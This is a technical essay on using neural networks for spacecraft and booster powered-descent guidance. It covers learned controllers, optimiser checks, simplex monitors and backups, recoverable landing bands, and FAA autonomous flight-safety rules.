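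Measuring performance also takes only a modest number of flights, but showing that one controller is better than another requires a fair comparison. InnoCube's standard controller was not built for accuracy, Astrobee's standard controller ran only in simulation for the comparison, and the X-62A's dogfight results are secret.

These trials are too small to show how often rare failures occur. Thirteen successes in 13 turns rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 21 per cent. Engineers therefore have to rely on the monitor and the backup to keep a rare failure from destroying the vehicle, and these trials tested them very little. Astrobee's backup took over once, and InnoCube's never did. Engineers can get more evidence by triggering the backup on purpose, as the Air Force did with Auto GCAS.

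## Neural networks for powered landing

InnoCube's network turned a satellite without an onboard solver. For powered landing, engineers have tried three ways of using a network. It can replace the optimiser and compute thrust directly from the lander's state. It can predict which limits the best plan will reach, so that the optimiser can leave out the rest. Or it can give the optimiser a starting guess. Replacing the optimiser saves the most time but gives up the most evidence for assuring the controller.

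### Why a network's running time is fixed

A network with seven inputs, three layers of 128 units and three outputs needs

7×128 + 128×128 + 128×128 + 128×3 = 34,048

multiplications for each command. The number is the same for every state, so nobody has to work out how many iterations the hardest case might take. Even at ten clock cycles per multiplication, a 200 MHz processor would finish in under 2 milliseconds. Dueri's convex solver took at least 0.4 seconds on a processor of that speed. Engineers still have to measure the time on the real hardware, because InnoCube's network needs only a third as many multiplications but takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's small processor.

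The drawback is that a network always returns a command. A convex solver reports when a landing is infeasible, as it did when Blackmore and colleagues' lander had too little fuel. In the same state, a network would still output a throttle setting and a thrust direction, with no sign that the landing was infeasible.

### Imitating optimal landings

*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Trends in Spacecraft Guidance Dynamics and Control* (2018) uses the name "guidance and control networks" for networks that learn optimal manoeuvres by imitation and could replace much of the onboard software. In *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo trained such networks to land spacecraft on the Moon in two-dimensional simulations, where the networks received the vehicle's exact state.

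The training examples came from Pontryagin's maximum principle, which also underlies the proof of lossless convexification. The solver guesses the initial costates, simulates the resulting flight, and corrects the guess until the lander reaches the target. This works only if the first guess is good, so Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo first solved an easier problem, in which the thrust varies smoothly, and gradually changed the objective to minimum fuel. They then repeatedly moved the starting state slightly and reused the previous costates as the next guess. They computed 135,000 landings for each vehicle and took 100 points from each landing, which gave 13.5 million pairs of state and command.

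Each command has its own small network, with five layers and about 3,400 weights. Depth helped more than size. A five-layer network with 16 units per layer made smaller errors than a two-layer network with almost four times as many weights.

Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo then let the networks fly 1,000 landings per vehicle. A landing counted as a success if the vehicle came within 10 metres of the target at no more than 0.7 metres per second, with additional limits on tilt for two of the vehicles. They also tested two vehicles from starting points outside the training range, which covered altitudes of 500 to 2,000 metres and up to 200 metres to either side:

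| Vehicle, minimum-fuel landing | Success inside the range | Average error inside the range | Success up to 100 m wider and 1,000 m higher or lower | Success up to 200 m wider and 2,000 m higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 2.5 m, 0.12 m/s | 88.8% | 57.8% |
| Spacecraft turned by a reaction wheel | 98.3% | 2.9 m, 0.07 m/s | 57.9% | 34.9% |
| Rocket with a swivelling engine | 95.0% | 2.0 m, 0.09 m/s | Not tested | Not tested |

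The successful landings inside the range were less than 1 per cent worse than the optimum. Some of the rocket's failures may have been harmless, because a landing counted as a success only if the rocket's tilt was within 0.02 degrees of vertical. Every point-mass landing succeeded, but that establishes only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such landings would fail.

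Outside the range, the results were much worse. From the most distant starting points, the point mass missed the target by an average of 521 metres, because some flights ended very far from it. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo's own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the networks avoid catastrophic failures far from normal conditions.

The networks could not exceed the thrust limits, because their output layers capped any command that was too large. But the simulations had no minimum thrust above zero and no glide-slope limit, the two constraints that cause most of the difficulty in convex guidance. The study also scored each flight at its closest approach to the target. Afterwards the rocket hovered nearby and the point mass kept swinging back and forth above the target, so a real lander would need a separate rule for shutting down its engine.

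### Learning to land by trial and error

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to land a 2,000 kg Mars lander that can rotate as well as change position. The network directly sets the thrust of four engines five times a second.

A network that starts with random commands would almost never land softly by accident, so a reward for good landings alone would teach it nothing. Gaudet and colleagues also rewarded it at every step for keeping close to a target velocity. This velocity points towards a spot 15 metres above the landing site, and its size is

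v₀(1 − e^(−t/20)),

where v₀ is the lander's initial speed and t is the distance to that spot divided by the current speed, in seconds. A lander that started at 100 metres per second should be moving at 63 metres per second when t is 20 and at 22 when t is 5. Below 15 metres, the target velocity points straight down. The network also lost points for using thrust, and tilting too far ended the simulated flight with a large penalty.

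Gaudet and colleagues trained the network on 300,000 simulated landings, randomly varying the lander's mass and the strength of gravity. They then tested it on 10,000 more, with random forces to represent wind. The goal was to land within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second. The average error along the direction of flight was 0.4 metres, and no landing was faster than about 1.4 metres per second or more than a few degrees from upright. The worst sideways error was 5.2 metres, so at least one landing missed the goal. None of the 10,000 test landings ended in a crash, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the network would crash in fewer than 3 in 10,000 landings under the simulated conditions.

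This network performed better from unfamiliar starting points than the imitation networks did. After the team raised the starting altitude to about 3,000 metres, it also landed accurately from an area three times as large as the one in training. Its inputs include the difference between the actual and target velocities, which is much the same when the lander starts farther away. Altitude is the only part of the lander's position that the network receives.

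The network's fuel use depends on the formula for the target velocity. In one landing it burned 290 kg, 16 per cent more than the 250 kg in an optimiser's plan. The comparison slightly favours the optimiser because its plan ignores rotation and the corrections needed to follow the plan.

Gaudet and colleagues could enforce the thrust limits by clipping the commands, but they imposed the tilt limit only through a penalty during training. They report that the trained network respected the tilt limit in tests, but they did not prove that it always would. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee stability, but argue that conventional guarantees hold only if the model of the vehicle is accurate. That is true, but 10,000 simulated landings test only 10,000 starting points, not every state in the model as a proof does.

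### Predicting which limits matter

Only some of the limits on a plan determine which plan is optimal. Suppose we want the smallest x that is at least 2, at least 1 and at most 10. Only the first limit matters, and a solver that ignored the others would still find x = 2. If a network wrongly kept only the second limit, the solver would return x = 1. A quick check against all three limits would show that this answer violates the first.

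Briden, Gurga and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Computational Efficiency for Powered Descent Guidance via Transformer-based Tight Constraint Prediction*, applied this idea to Mars landings with lossless convexification. They solved the landing problem for a wide range of starting states and limits, which gave 242,293 examples, and trained two transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In flight, the method would work as follows:

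1. One network labels each of 397 limits as binding or not, and the other predicts the best flight time.
2. A solver computes a plan that respects only the limits labelled as binding.
3. The full solver checks this plan against all the limits.
4. If the plan fails, the full solver starts again without the prediction.

The first network gets 94 per cent of the labels right, so a typical landing has about 24 wrong labels. Labelling too many limits as binding only adds computation. Missing a limit that matters can produce a plan that breaks it, which the check then rejects. In 775 test cases, 84 per cent of the plans passed. The others usually failed because the predicted flight time was too short. The tests compared plans without simulating a lander following them, so they did not measure landing error.

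The method took 0.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.67 seconds for the full solver alone, but the time varies widely depending on whether the plan passes. If a full solution takes its usual time, a plan that passes needs about 0.1 seconds and one that fails needs about 1.8 seconds, slightly longer than using the full solver alone.

Briden and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed to be safe and optimal. Every plan that passes the check satisfies the limits, but it is optimal only for the predicted flight time, which was typically off by about 10 seconds. The check does not search for a better flight time, so a plan can pass even though a longer or shorter flight would use less fuel.

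A later paper, *Tight Constraint Prediction of Six-Degree-of-Freedom Transformer-based Powered Descent Guidance* (2025), extends the method to landers that rotate. Their trajectories need successive convexification, which solves a sequence of convex problems. The network predicts the binding limits for each problem and supplies the path from which the sequence starts.

### A starting guess on the space station

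On 13 February 2025, three months before the reinforcement-learning test on Astrobee, another team used the same robot to test starting guesses from a neural network (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025, *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*). Their planner used a form of successive convexification that normally starts from a straight line to the goal, called a cold start. The planner limits how far each new path may move from the previous one and raises the penalty for violating constraints until the plan satisfies them. If the penalty grows too large, the planner reports failure.

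The team trained a network on about 13,000 solved examples. From the start, the goal and the size and position of an obstacle, the network predicts the whole path and the commands as cubic curves. The planner uses this prediction as a warm start. The robot flew 18 trajectories, and the team compared both kinds of start on the same tasks:

| Task | Cold start: iterations (time) | Warm start: iterations (time) |
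|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) |
| Turning | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) |
| Avoiding an obstacle like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) |
| Avoiding an unfamiliar obstacle | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) |

Planning a move without turning is a convex problem, so the solver did not need a better initial guess. Turning and avoiding obstacles make the problem nonconvex, and the network's guess then roughly halved the solver's work if the obstacles were similar to those in its training data. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network's path often went straight through them, and the solver needed many iterations to repair it. The obstacles existed only in software, so a bad plan could not have caused a collision with one.

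Banerjee and colleagues report that both starts led to the same trajectories at nearly the same cost, but their averages agree only for the tasks without obstacles. The average cost of the plans from warm starts was 32 per cent lower with familiar obstacles and 12 per cent higher with unfamiliar ones. This is probably because these problems have several local optima, and the starting guess affects which one the solver finds. A poor guess can therefore make the plan worse as well as slower to compute.

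The experiment did not include a landing. The largest position errors occurred in parts of the module with few visual features, where Astrobee's estimate of its own position drifted even when the plan was good. The team chose better locations and prepared to abort and steer the robot remotely.

### What happens to the guarantees

The three designs keep different parts of what convex guidance guarantees:

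| Guarantee | Network replaces the optimiser | Network predicts binding limits | Network supplies a starting guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for a given flight time | No | Yes, for the predicted time | Yes if the problem is convex, otherwise a local optimum at best |
| Plan respects all limits | Only those on the commands, by clipping | Yes, if it passes the check | Yes, if the solver converges |
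| Known maximum amount of work | Yes, always the same | Yes, but higher than without the network | Same as without the network |
| Report when no plan exists | No | Yes, from the full solver | Yes if the problem is convex, otherwise without proof |

When an optimiser checks the answer, a wrong prediction wastes time but does not produce an unsafe plan. Engineers therefore need much less evidence about the network. They don't have to explain its weights or prove anything about its outputs, because they rely on the solver and the check.

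Lost time can still endanger a lander. One falling at 75 metres per second loses 135 metres of altitude during the 1.8 seconds that a failed prediction takes. The flight software therefore needs a rule for what to do if no new plan is ready in time. For example, the lander could keep following its last accepted plan. If the computer can run both solvers at once, it could also start the full solver alongside the reduced one, so that a failed prediction adds no delay.

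Engineers have to set the deadline for the slow cases, so a lower average computing time does not let them shorten it. It does free the computer for other tasks or let the lander replan more often. On Astrobee, the load on the processor varied between tests, and Banerjee and colleagues had to adjust the iteration limit and the required accuracy so that the computation finished in time.

### Checking a network that replaces the optimiser

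Engineers can also add a check to the first design, most directly by simulating the rest of the landing before the lander commits to it. The computer applies the network's command to a model of the lander, calculates the next state, runs the network on that state, and repeats these steps until touchdown. It then checks the thrust, path, fuel and landing speed against their limits. If the simulated landing breaks any of them, the lander uses a backup.

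This takes away much of the speed advantage. At five commands a second, a 60-second landing needs 300 runs of the network. Each run takes 34,048 multiplications, so at ten clock cycles per multiplication, a 200 MHz processor would need about half a second for all 300, roughly as long as Dueri's solver took for a single flight time. A network with 2,500 weights would need only about 0.04 seconds. A failed simulation also doesn't prove that no safe landing exists, because a different series of commands might have worked.

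A simulation can show that a plan is safe, but not how much more fuel it uses than the optimal plan. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control*, Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019) train a second network to bound this excess. The first network outputs a plan and the second outputs a solution to the dual problem. The excess can be no larger than the duality gap between them.

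In the earlier example, two thrusters must deliver 10 kilonewtons between them, and they burn 2 and 3 kg of fuel per kilonewton. Suppose the first network's plan takes 9.5 kilonewtons from the more efficient thruster and 0.5 from the other, which burns 20.5 kg in total. The second network outputs a rate of 1.9 kg per kilonewton. Both thrusters burn more than that, so every plan must burn at least 19 kg, and the first network's plan wastes at most 1.5 kg. The actual waste is 0.5 kg, because the best plan burns 20 kg.

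If the second network proposed 2.1 kg instead, the check would reject that figure, because the more efficient thruster needs less than that. A mistake by the second network can therefore make the check reject a good plan but not accept a bad one, and the check works even if neither network is trustworthy.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, where the controller adjusts the forces that turn and tilt the body. They trained the networks on 1,000 examples and tested each on 3,216 more. That number comes from the formula

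N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

with ε = 0.005 and β = 10⁻⁷. If a network passes all N tests, we can be almost certain that it fails in at most 0.5 per cent of cases drawn in the same way. In 100,000 further tests, the duality gap exceeded the chosen limit in only 0.005 per cent of cases. The networks took 0.023 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.5 and 2.4 for two leading solvers.

When the check fails, a backup controller takes over. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019), a fuller version of the work, suggests using either a simple, cautious controller or a solver that starts from the networks' answers. If the backup is a solver, the car again needs a deadline policy.

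A landing would be a harder test. The car's plan consisted of nine numbers, while Blackmore and colleagues' landing plans had 220. A landing plan must also end exactly at the target with zero velocity, and a network's output will almost never do so. Engineers would have to accept a small range of final positions and speeds and show that the lander can touch down safely anywhere within that range.

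*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that always keeps a safe plan in reserve in case a check fails. At each step, a neural network proposes a complete series of commands. The controller adopts the proposal if it respects all the limits and does at least as well as the reserve plan on the control objective. Otherwise, it continues with the reserve plan. In two simulated benchmark problems, an unprotected network failed, while the protected one stayed safe and was still orders of magnitude faster than an optimiser.

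For a lander, the reserve could be the unused part of the last accepted plan. If that plan led safely to the ground, the rest of it does too, as long as the lander has followed it exactly. The first plan has to come from somewhere else, such as a solver that runs before the descent begins. Wind or a weak engine can take the lander off the planned path, and the remaining commands may then no longer lead to the target. The guarantee therefore needs margins for such errors, and the plan must leave enough thrust to correct them.

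### How much speed the networks add

The main argument for using a network is speed, but the size of the speedup depends on the solver used for comparison. Briden and colleagues compared their method with a general-purpose solver that took 1.67 seconds. Their introduction lists custom solvers that need less than 5 milliseconds for a point-mass landing with about 25 time points, and 14 to 70 milliseconds for landers that rotate. These times come from different computers and smaller problems, so the comparison is rough, but a custom solver without a network appears to be many times faster than their network with a general solver.

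The goal is to compute a landing plan in less than a second on a flight processor. According to Sprague, a custom solver already does this on NASA's flight computer, even for landers that rotate.

Briden and colleagues reply that engineers have to verify a custom solver again whenever the problem changes, but a general solver only once. This is a reasonable argument, since a custom solver's code can be very long. But their networks have 9.4 million adjustable values and apply to one lander with a fixed engine and mass. A new lander would need new training data and tests, though the full solver would still catch unsafe plans.

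The speed advantage can also shrink on small processors. In the second study by Zhang and colleagues, the networks were up to 62 times faster on a laptop than an optimiser, but only up to 10 times faster on a car's control unit.

Custom solvers can plan a point-mass landing in milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to give up the optimiser's guarantees for that problem. The case for a network is stronger when the problem is not convex and the solver is slow on the actual vehicle. On Astrobee, a good starting guess saved about seven seconds per plan around familiar obstacles, and the solver still checked the result.

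## A landing rocket with no safe state to fall back on

A network could replace the optimiser during a booster's landing burn, with a monitor and a trusted backup around it. The simplex argument requires that the backup can always keep the vehicle safe. An aeroplane can climb away and circle, and a taxiing aircraft can brake. A booster a few seconds from touchdown can do neither, and its only safe end state is upright on the pad with the engine off.

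Some boosters cannot hover, because with nearly empty tanks they weigh less than their engine's lowest thrust. Blackmore (2017) explains in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* that SpaceX's Falcon 9 therefore has to reach zero velocity at exactly zero altitude. It crashes if it is still falling when it reaches the ground. If it stops too high, it starts to rise again, and the only option is to cut the engines and fall. Landers rarely carry enough fuel for a second attempt.

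### The recoverable band

Suppose a booster falls straight down and its engine can slow it at 10 to 20 metres per second squared, after allowing for gravity. The engine cannot restart, so once it lights, it has to burn until touchdown. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a metres. At 200 metres per second, that is 1,000 metres at full thrust and 2,000 metres at minimum thrust. The booster will therefore hit the ground if the engine lights below 1,000 metres, and will stop in the air even at minimum thrust if it lights above 2,000 metres.

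At a steady 200 metres per second, the booster falls through this band in five seconds, so the software has that long to light the engine. After ignition, the booster has to stay inside a band that narrows with the square of its speed. At 20 metres per second, the band runs from 10 to 20 metres above the ground.

A monitor can check whether the booster is in the band using a single number, v²/2h, where h is the height. This is the steady deceleration that would stop the booster at the ground, and it must stay between 10 and 20. The simplest backup would command that deceleration. Auto GCAS mainly has to keep an F-16 from getting too low, but this monitor has to enforce both an upper and a lower limit, and moving away from one brings the booster closer to the other.

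A controller trained to save fuel will tend towards the lower edge. Landing from 1,000 metres at full thrust takes 10 seconds, while landing from 2,000 metres at minimum thrust takes 20. The longer burn uses a third more fuel because the engine must also cancel gravity throughout. But the lower edge leaves no margin for a weak engine. Even if the engine lights at 1,200 metres, the booster hits the ground at 63 metres per second if the engine can slow it at only 15 metres per second squared.

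### Why a late switch gains little

Suppose the monitor decides to switch when the booster is falling at 20 metres per second, and the backup takes effect half a second later. Without thrust, the booster would fall at least 10 metres in that time, which is the whole width of the band. The engine is running, so it falls slightly less, but the monitor cannot know what the main controller will command during the delay:

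- **Minimum thrust.** The booster falls 8.75 metres and slows to 15 metres per second. The backup then needs at least another 5.6 metres to stop it, so the booster must have been at least 14.4 metres up when the monitor decided.
- **Full thrust.** The booster falls 7.5 metres and slows to 10 metres per second. Even at minimum thrust it will now stop within 5 metres, so it must have been at most 12.5 metres up.

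No height satisfies both conditions. The same calculation at other speeds gives these bands:

| Speed (m/s) | Recoverable band (m) | Band that allows for a half-second delay (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,049–1,903 |
| 100 | 250–500 | 274–453 |
| 50 | 63–125 | 74–103 |
| 25 | 16–31 | A single height, 21 |
| 20 | 10–20 | None |

For this engine, a delay of τ seconds makes switching unreliable at any speed below 50τ metres per second. A half-second delay puts that limit at 25 metres per second, a speed at which the booster is between 1.25 and 2.5 seconds from touchdown. Reducing the delay to a tenth of a second would lower the limit to 5 metres per second, but the delay includes the time the engine takes to change its thrust, which faster software cannot shorten.

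Sensor errors narrow the band further. At 20 metres per second, errors of up to 1 metre in height and 1 metre per second in speed reduce it to between about 12 and 17 metres, even with no delay. Landing legs that can absorb a touchdown at 3 metres per second widen the band by only about 0.7 metres.

The backup is much more useful early in the burn. At 200 metres per second, the half-second delay takes up only 15 per cent of the band. Engineers need other ways to limit the harm from a failure near the ground.

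### Aiming away from the pad

On 5 December 2018, a Falcon 9 booster was returning to Cape Canaveral when a hydraulic pump stalled. The pump powered the grid fins, the lattice-shaped surfaces that steer the booster through the air. Video showed the booster spinning as it descended (SpaceNews, 2018). Its engines stopped the spin just in time, and it came down intact in the sea just offshore. *Splashdown! SpaceX Rocket Topples into Water Following Technical Glitch* (Laursen, 2018) reports that SpaceX had made 27 successful landings since June 2016.

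The booster missed the land because its target point was still at sea. Hans Koenigsmann, a SpaceX vice president, explained the method at a press conference covered in SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Successfully Launches Dragon to ISS, But First Stage Landing Goes Awry*. The target point is at sea as the booster descends, and onboard systems move it towards the landing zone during the landing burn. Koenigsmann said a safety function "makes sure the vehicle does not go on land until everything is OK" (quoted in Kremer, 2018).

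An ordinary monitor has to recognise a fault and then act, so it gives no protection if it stops working. If the booster instead needs a positive result from its checks before it may aim for land, it comes down in the water if the checker stops working. With this design, engineers don't have to predict every fault, as long as the checks cover everything the booster needs for the rest of the landing.

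The checks still have to finish while the booster can move far enough sideways. Suppose the booster tilts by about 5 degrees, which gives it a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It has to speed up sideways for half of the remaining time T and slow down for the other half, so it can move

2T²/4 metres.

That is about 85 metres with 13 seconds left and 12.5 metres with 5 seconds left. Any fault after the move can still cause a crash on or near the pad. The method also protects people and buildings rather than the booster, which came down in the sea in 2018.

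### Keeping several landing sites within reach

A Mars lander may not see rocks or slopes at its landing site until it is close. If it has already committed to that site, it may be too late to reach another. *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe, 2025) describes a way to keep several sites reachable for as long as possible.

If two sites are 60 metres apart and the sideways acceleration is the same as before, a lander descending directly above one site can still reach the other until 11 seconds before touchdown. A lander descending above the midpoint has to move only 30 metres to reach either site, so it can wait until 7.7 seconds before touchdown to choose. Descending between the sites therefore gives it about three more seconds to examine the ground.

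For the general problem, Elango and colleagues define, for each target and time step, the set of states that the vehicle can reach by then and from which it can still get to the target in the time left. Where the sets for several targets overlap, the vehicle can still choose any of those targets. Once the overlap is empty, that combination of targets never becomes available again. The best solution therefore looks like a tree, with a shared trunk and a branch wherever the vehicle gives up a target.

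These sets are intractable to compute for nonlinear systems with more than four state variables, and even a point-mass lander has seven. Elango and colleagues use the sets to work out what a solution looks like, then find approximate solutions with convex solvers, or with a form of successive convexification for nonlinear vehicles. They also limit each path's total cost, because waiting uses fuel that the lander may need later. They demonstrate the method on quadrotors, which are far more forgiving than a booster because they can hover.

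*HALO* (2023) extends the idea to landers that find hazards on the way down. Its planner always keeps a minimum number of candidate sites. When the vehicle gives up some of them, the planner gets replacements from the hazard-detection software. At each branch point, the vehicle commits to the site it is about to lose only if that site scores better than all the others.

Keeping several landing sites open helps if one turns out to be unsuitable, but it does little to protect against a bad controller, because the range of states from which the lander can recover narrows on the approach to any site.

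### New guidance on a rocket with its own safety software

Engineers can test an unproven controller on a rocket that already has a trusted one. Masten's Xombie, which flew JPL's convex guidance, also carried guidance from other organisations while Masten's own software monitored the flight.

One of these was GENIE, a guidance and control system from Draper, a US research laboratory. SpaceNews reports that GENIE flew Xombie to a height of nearly 500 metres and landed it almost 300 metres from its starting point. Masten's software monitored flight safety throughout. The team had worked up to this flight through simulations, tethered flights and shorter free flights.

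NASA's *Masten's Xombie Flight Tests Astrobotic's Autonomous Landing System* describes another test, in which the override is clearer. The space company Astrobotic had built a system that used cameras and an inertial sensor to find a safe landing place. In February the system collected data on board Xombie, but the rocket accepted no commands from it. On 20 June the rocket climbed to 260 metres, and the system steered it around sandbags that stood in for hazards. If the system had chosen a landing point other than the two open pads, Masten's software would have overridden it and landed the rocket safely.

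This rule is easy to check because it concerns the chosen landing point, and the software can apply it while the rocket still has height and time to spare. An equally simple rule would be harder to write for an unproven controller that sets the throttle directly. Neither account reports that Masten's software had to take over, so these flights show that the arrangement is practical but not how well the backup works.

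### Units that end the flight

Larger rockets carry an autonomous flight safety system as a last line of defence. This independent unit ends the flight when the rocket breaks preset rules, often by destroying the rocket, and makes no attempt to land it. These units are replacing the ground staff and equipment that used to do this job.

The rules limit where the rocket can be and where it can be going. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) covers maximum and minimum altitude, direction of flight and the angle of the flight path. Another common limit applies to the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped now. The guidance also covers how long a rocket may keep flying after the unit loses tracking data.

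Part 450, the FAA's rules for launches and re-entries, requires the system to end the flight in three situations:

1. Valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit.
2. The rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the safety system, and flying on could take it across a limit.
3. The tracking data are invalid, and flying on could take the rocket across a limit.

The limits must allow for the delay before the system acts, as a simplex monitor's limits do. If the impact point is moving towards a town at 500 metres per second and the system needs two seconds to act, the limit must be at least a kilometre from the town, plus the distance debris could spread. Ending the flight must also not put the public at greater risk than letting it continue.

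One of the required limits works much like SpaceX's landing method. If a critical measurement is outside its expected range, the rocket may not enter a phase of flight that exposes many more people to danger.

How reliable the system must be depends on what it guards against. For each foreseeable failure, the operator calculates the average number of casualties among people outside the controlled area if that failure happens. Part 450 and FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide to the less demanding class, set these levels:

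| Average casualties if the failure happens | Required reliability, at 95 per cent confidence | Successful tests in a row that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 90% (draft guidance) | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 or less | No such system required for this purpose | None |

Operators meet the highest level by combining analysis of the design with tests of its components, rather than by destroying 3,000 rockets. The requirement is far less strict than the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours that applies to airliners, because the safety system has to work only on the rare flights that go wrong.

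The unit must also keep working when the rest of the rocket fails. Part 450 requires the data the unit needs to remain available during a malfunction. The draft circular describes redundancy and physical separation as common ways to prevent a single event from disabling the whole system. If the hardware cannot survive the conditions in which it may have to act, the FAA counts its reliability as zero.

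For public safety, this is a strong form of the simplex architecture. It protects people on the ground equally well whether a convex solver or a neural network controls the rocket, because destroying the rocket over an empty area counts as a safe outcome.

### Why destruction cannot protect a crew

NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) says that designers of units for uncrewed rockets worry most about a unit failing to destroy the rocket when it should. Such a unit therefore destroys the rocket after many unrecoverable internal errors. On a crewed rocket, the people aboard need protection from the unit itself, so a single fault must not cause it to destroy the rocket.

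Crewed flights may also need a delay before destruction so that the crew can escape, and designers have to decide whether people on board or on the ground can override the unit. The rocket keeps flying during the delay, so the limits have to be set further from populated areas. If the impact point is moving at 500 metres per second, a five-second delay adds 2.5 kilometres to that distance.

During a launch, an escape system may save the crew if it can carry them clear of the rocket. During the last seconds of a landing, a safety unit that destroys the vehicle cannot protect the people aboard, so they depend on the controller, the engine and any backup that can still act in time.

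### What a learned controller would need to fly the final burn

Engineers could divide the landing burn according to how much a backup can still do.

Conventional software should decide whether the booster may aim for the pad. The network would then have no authority over the decision that protects the public, even if it controlled the throttle and steering for the rest of the burn.

From ignition down to about 50 metres per second, a monitor could guard both edges of the band. The backup would have to run alongside the network and continuously recalculate its own command so that it could take over with minimal delay. The monitor would need height and speed measurements that are independent of the network and have known error limits. Engineers would also have to trigger the backup deliberately in flight tests, at both edges of the band and with less than full engine power.

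The simplest solution for the last few seconds is to hand control to a conventional controller on every flight. In the vertical example, the network would have to deliver the booster at 50 metres per second between 63 and 125 metres up, or within a narrower range to allow for errors. Engineers can test this precise requirement in simulation and try to prove that the network meets it. Because the handover is planned, the conventional controller can also prepare for it.

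For the network to fly all the way to the ground, closed-loop verification has to replace the backup for the final stretch. The proof would cover only speeds below 25 metres per second and heights below about 31 metres. For vertical motion alone, the state consists of height, speed and mass, and verifiers already handle simple control tasks with three state variables. A real booster also tilts, turns and drifts, which raises the number of variables to at least 13, and the proof would have to allow for wind, sensor errors and the engine's slow response.

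Part 450 would not prevent an operator from trying this on an uncrewed booster. Its software requirements also cover data that could endanger the public, so they would apply to the weights of a network that could do that. The more control the network has over the danger, the more rigorously the operator must verify it. The network has less control if the booster aims at the sea until late in its descent and carries an independent safety unit, so the operator might need less evidence about the network. The owner could then decide how many boosters it is willing to lose.

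With people aboard, losing the vehicle is no longer acceptable. Even a 99.9 per cent success rate would mean an average of one crash per thousand landings, and demonstrating that rate directly would take about 3,000 landings without a failure. Designers might do better to change the rocket by giving it an engine that can reduce its thrust below the booster's weight. This removes the upper edge of the band for as long as the fuel lasts. The booster could then slow down early and hover if necessary, which would give a backup time to act, but it would have to carry more fuel on every flight.
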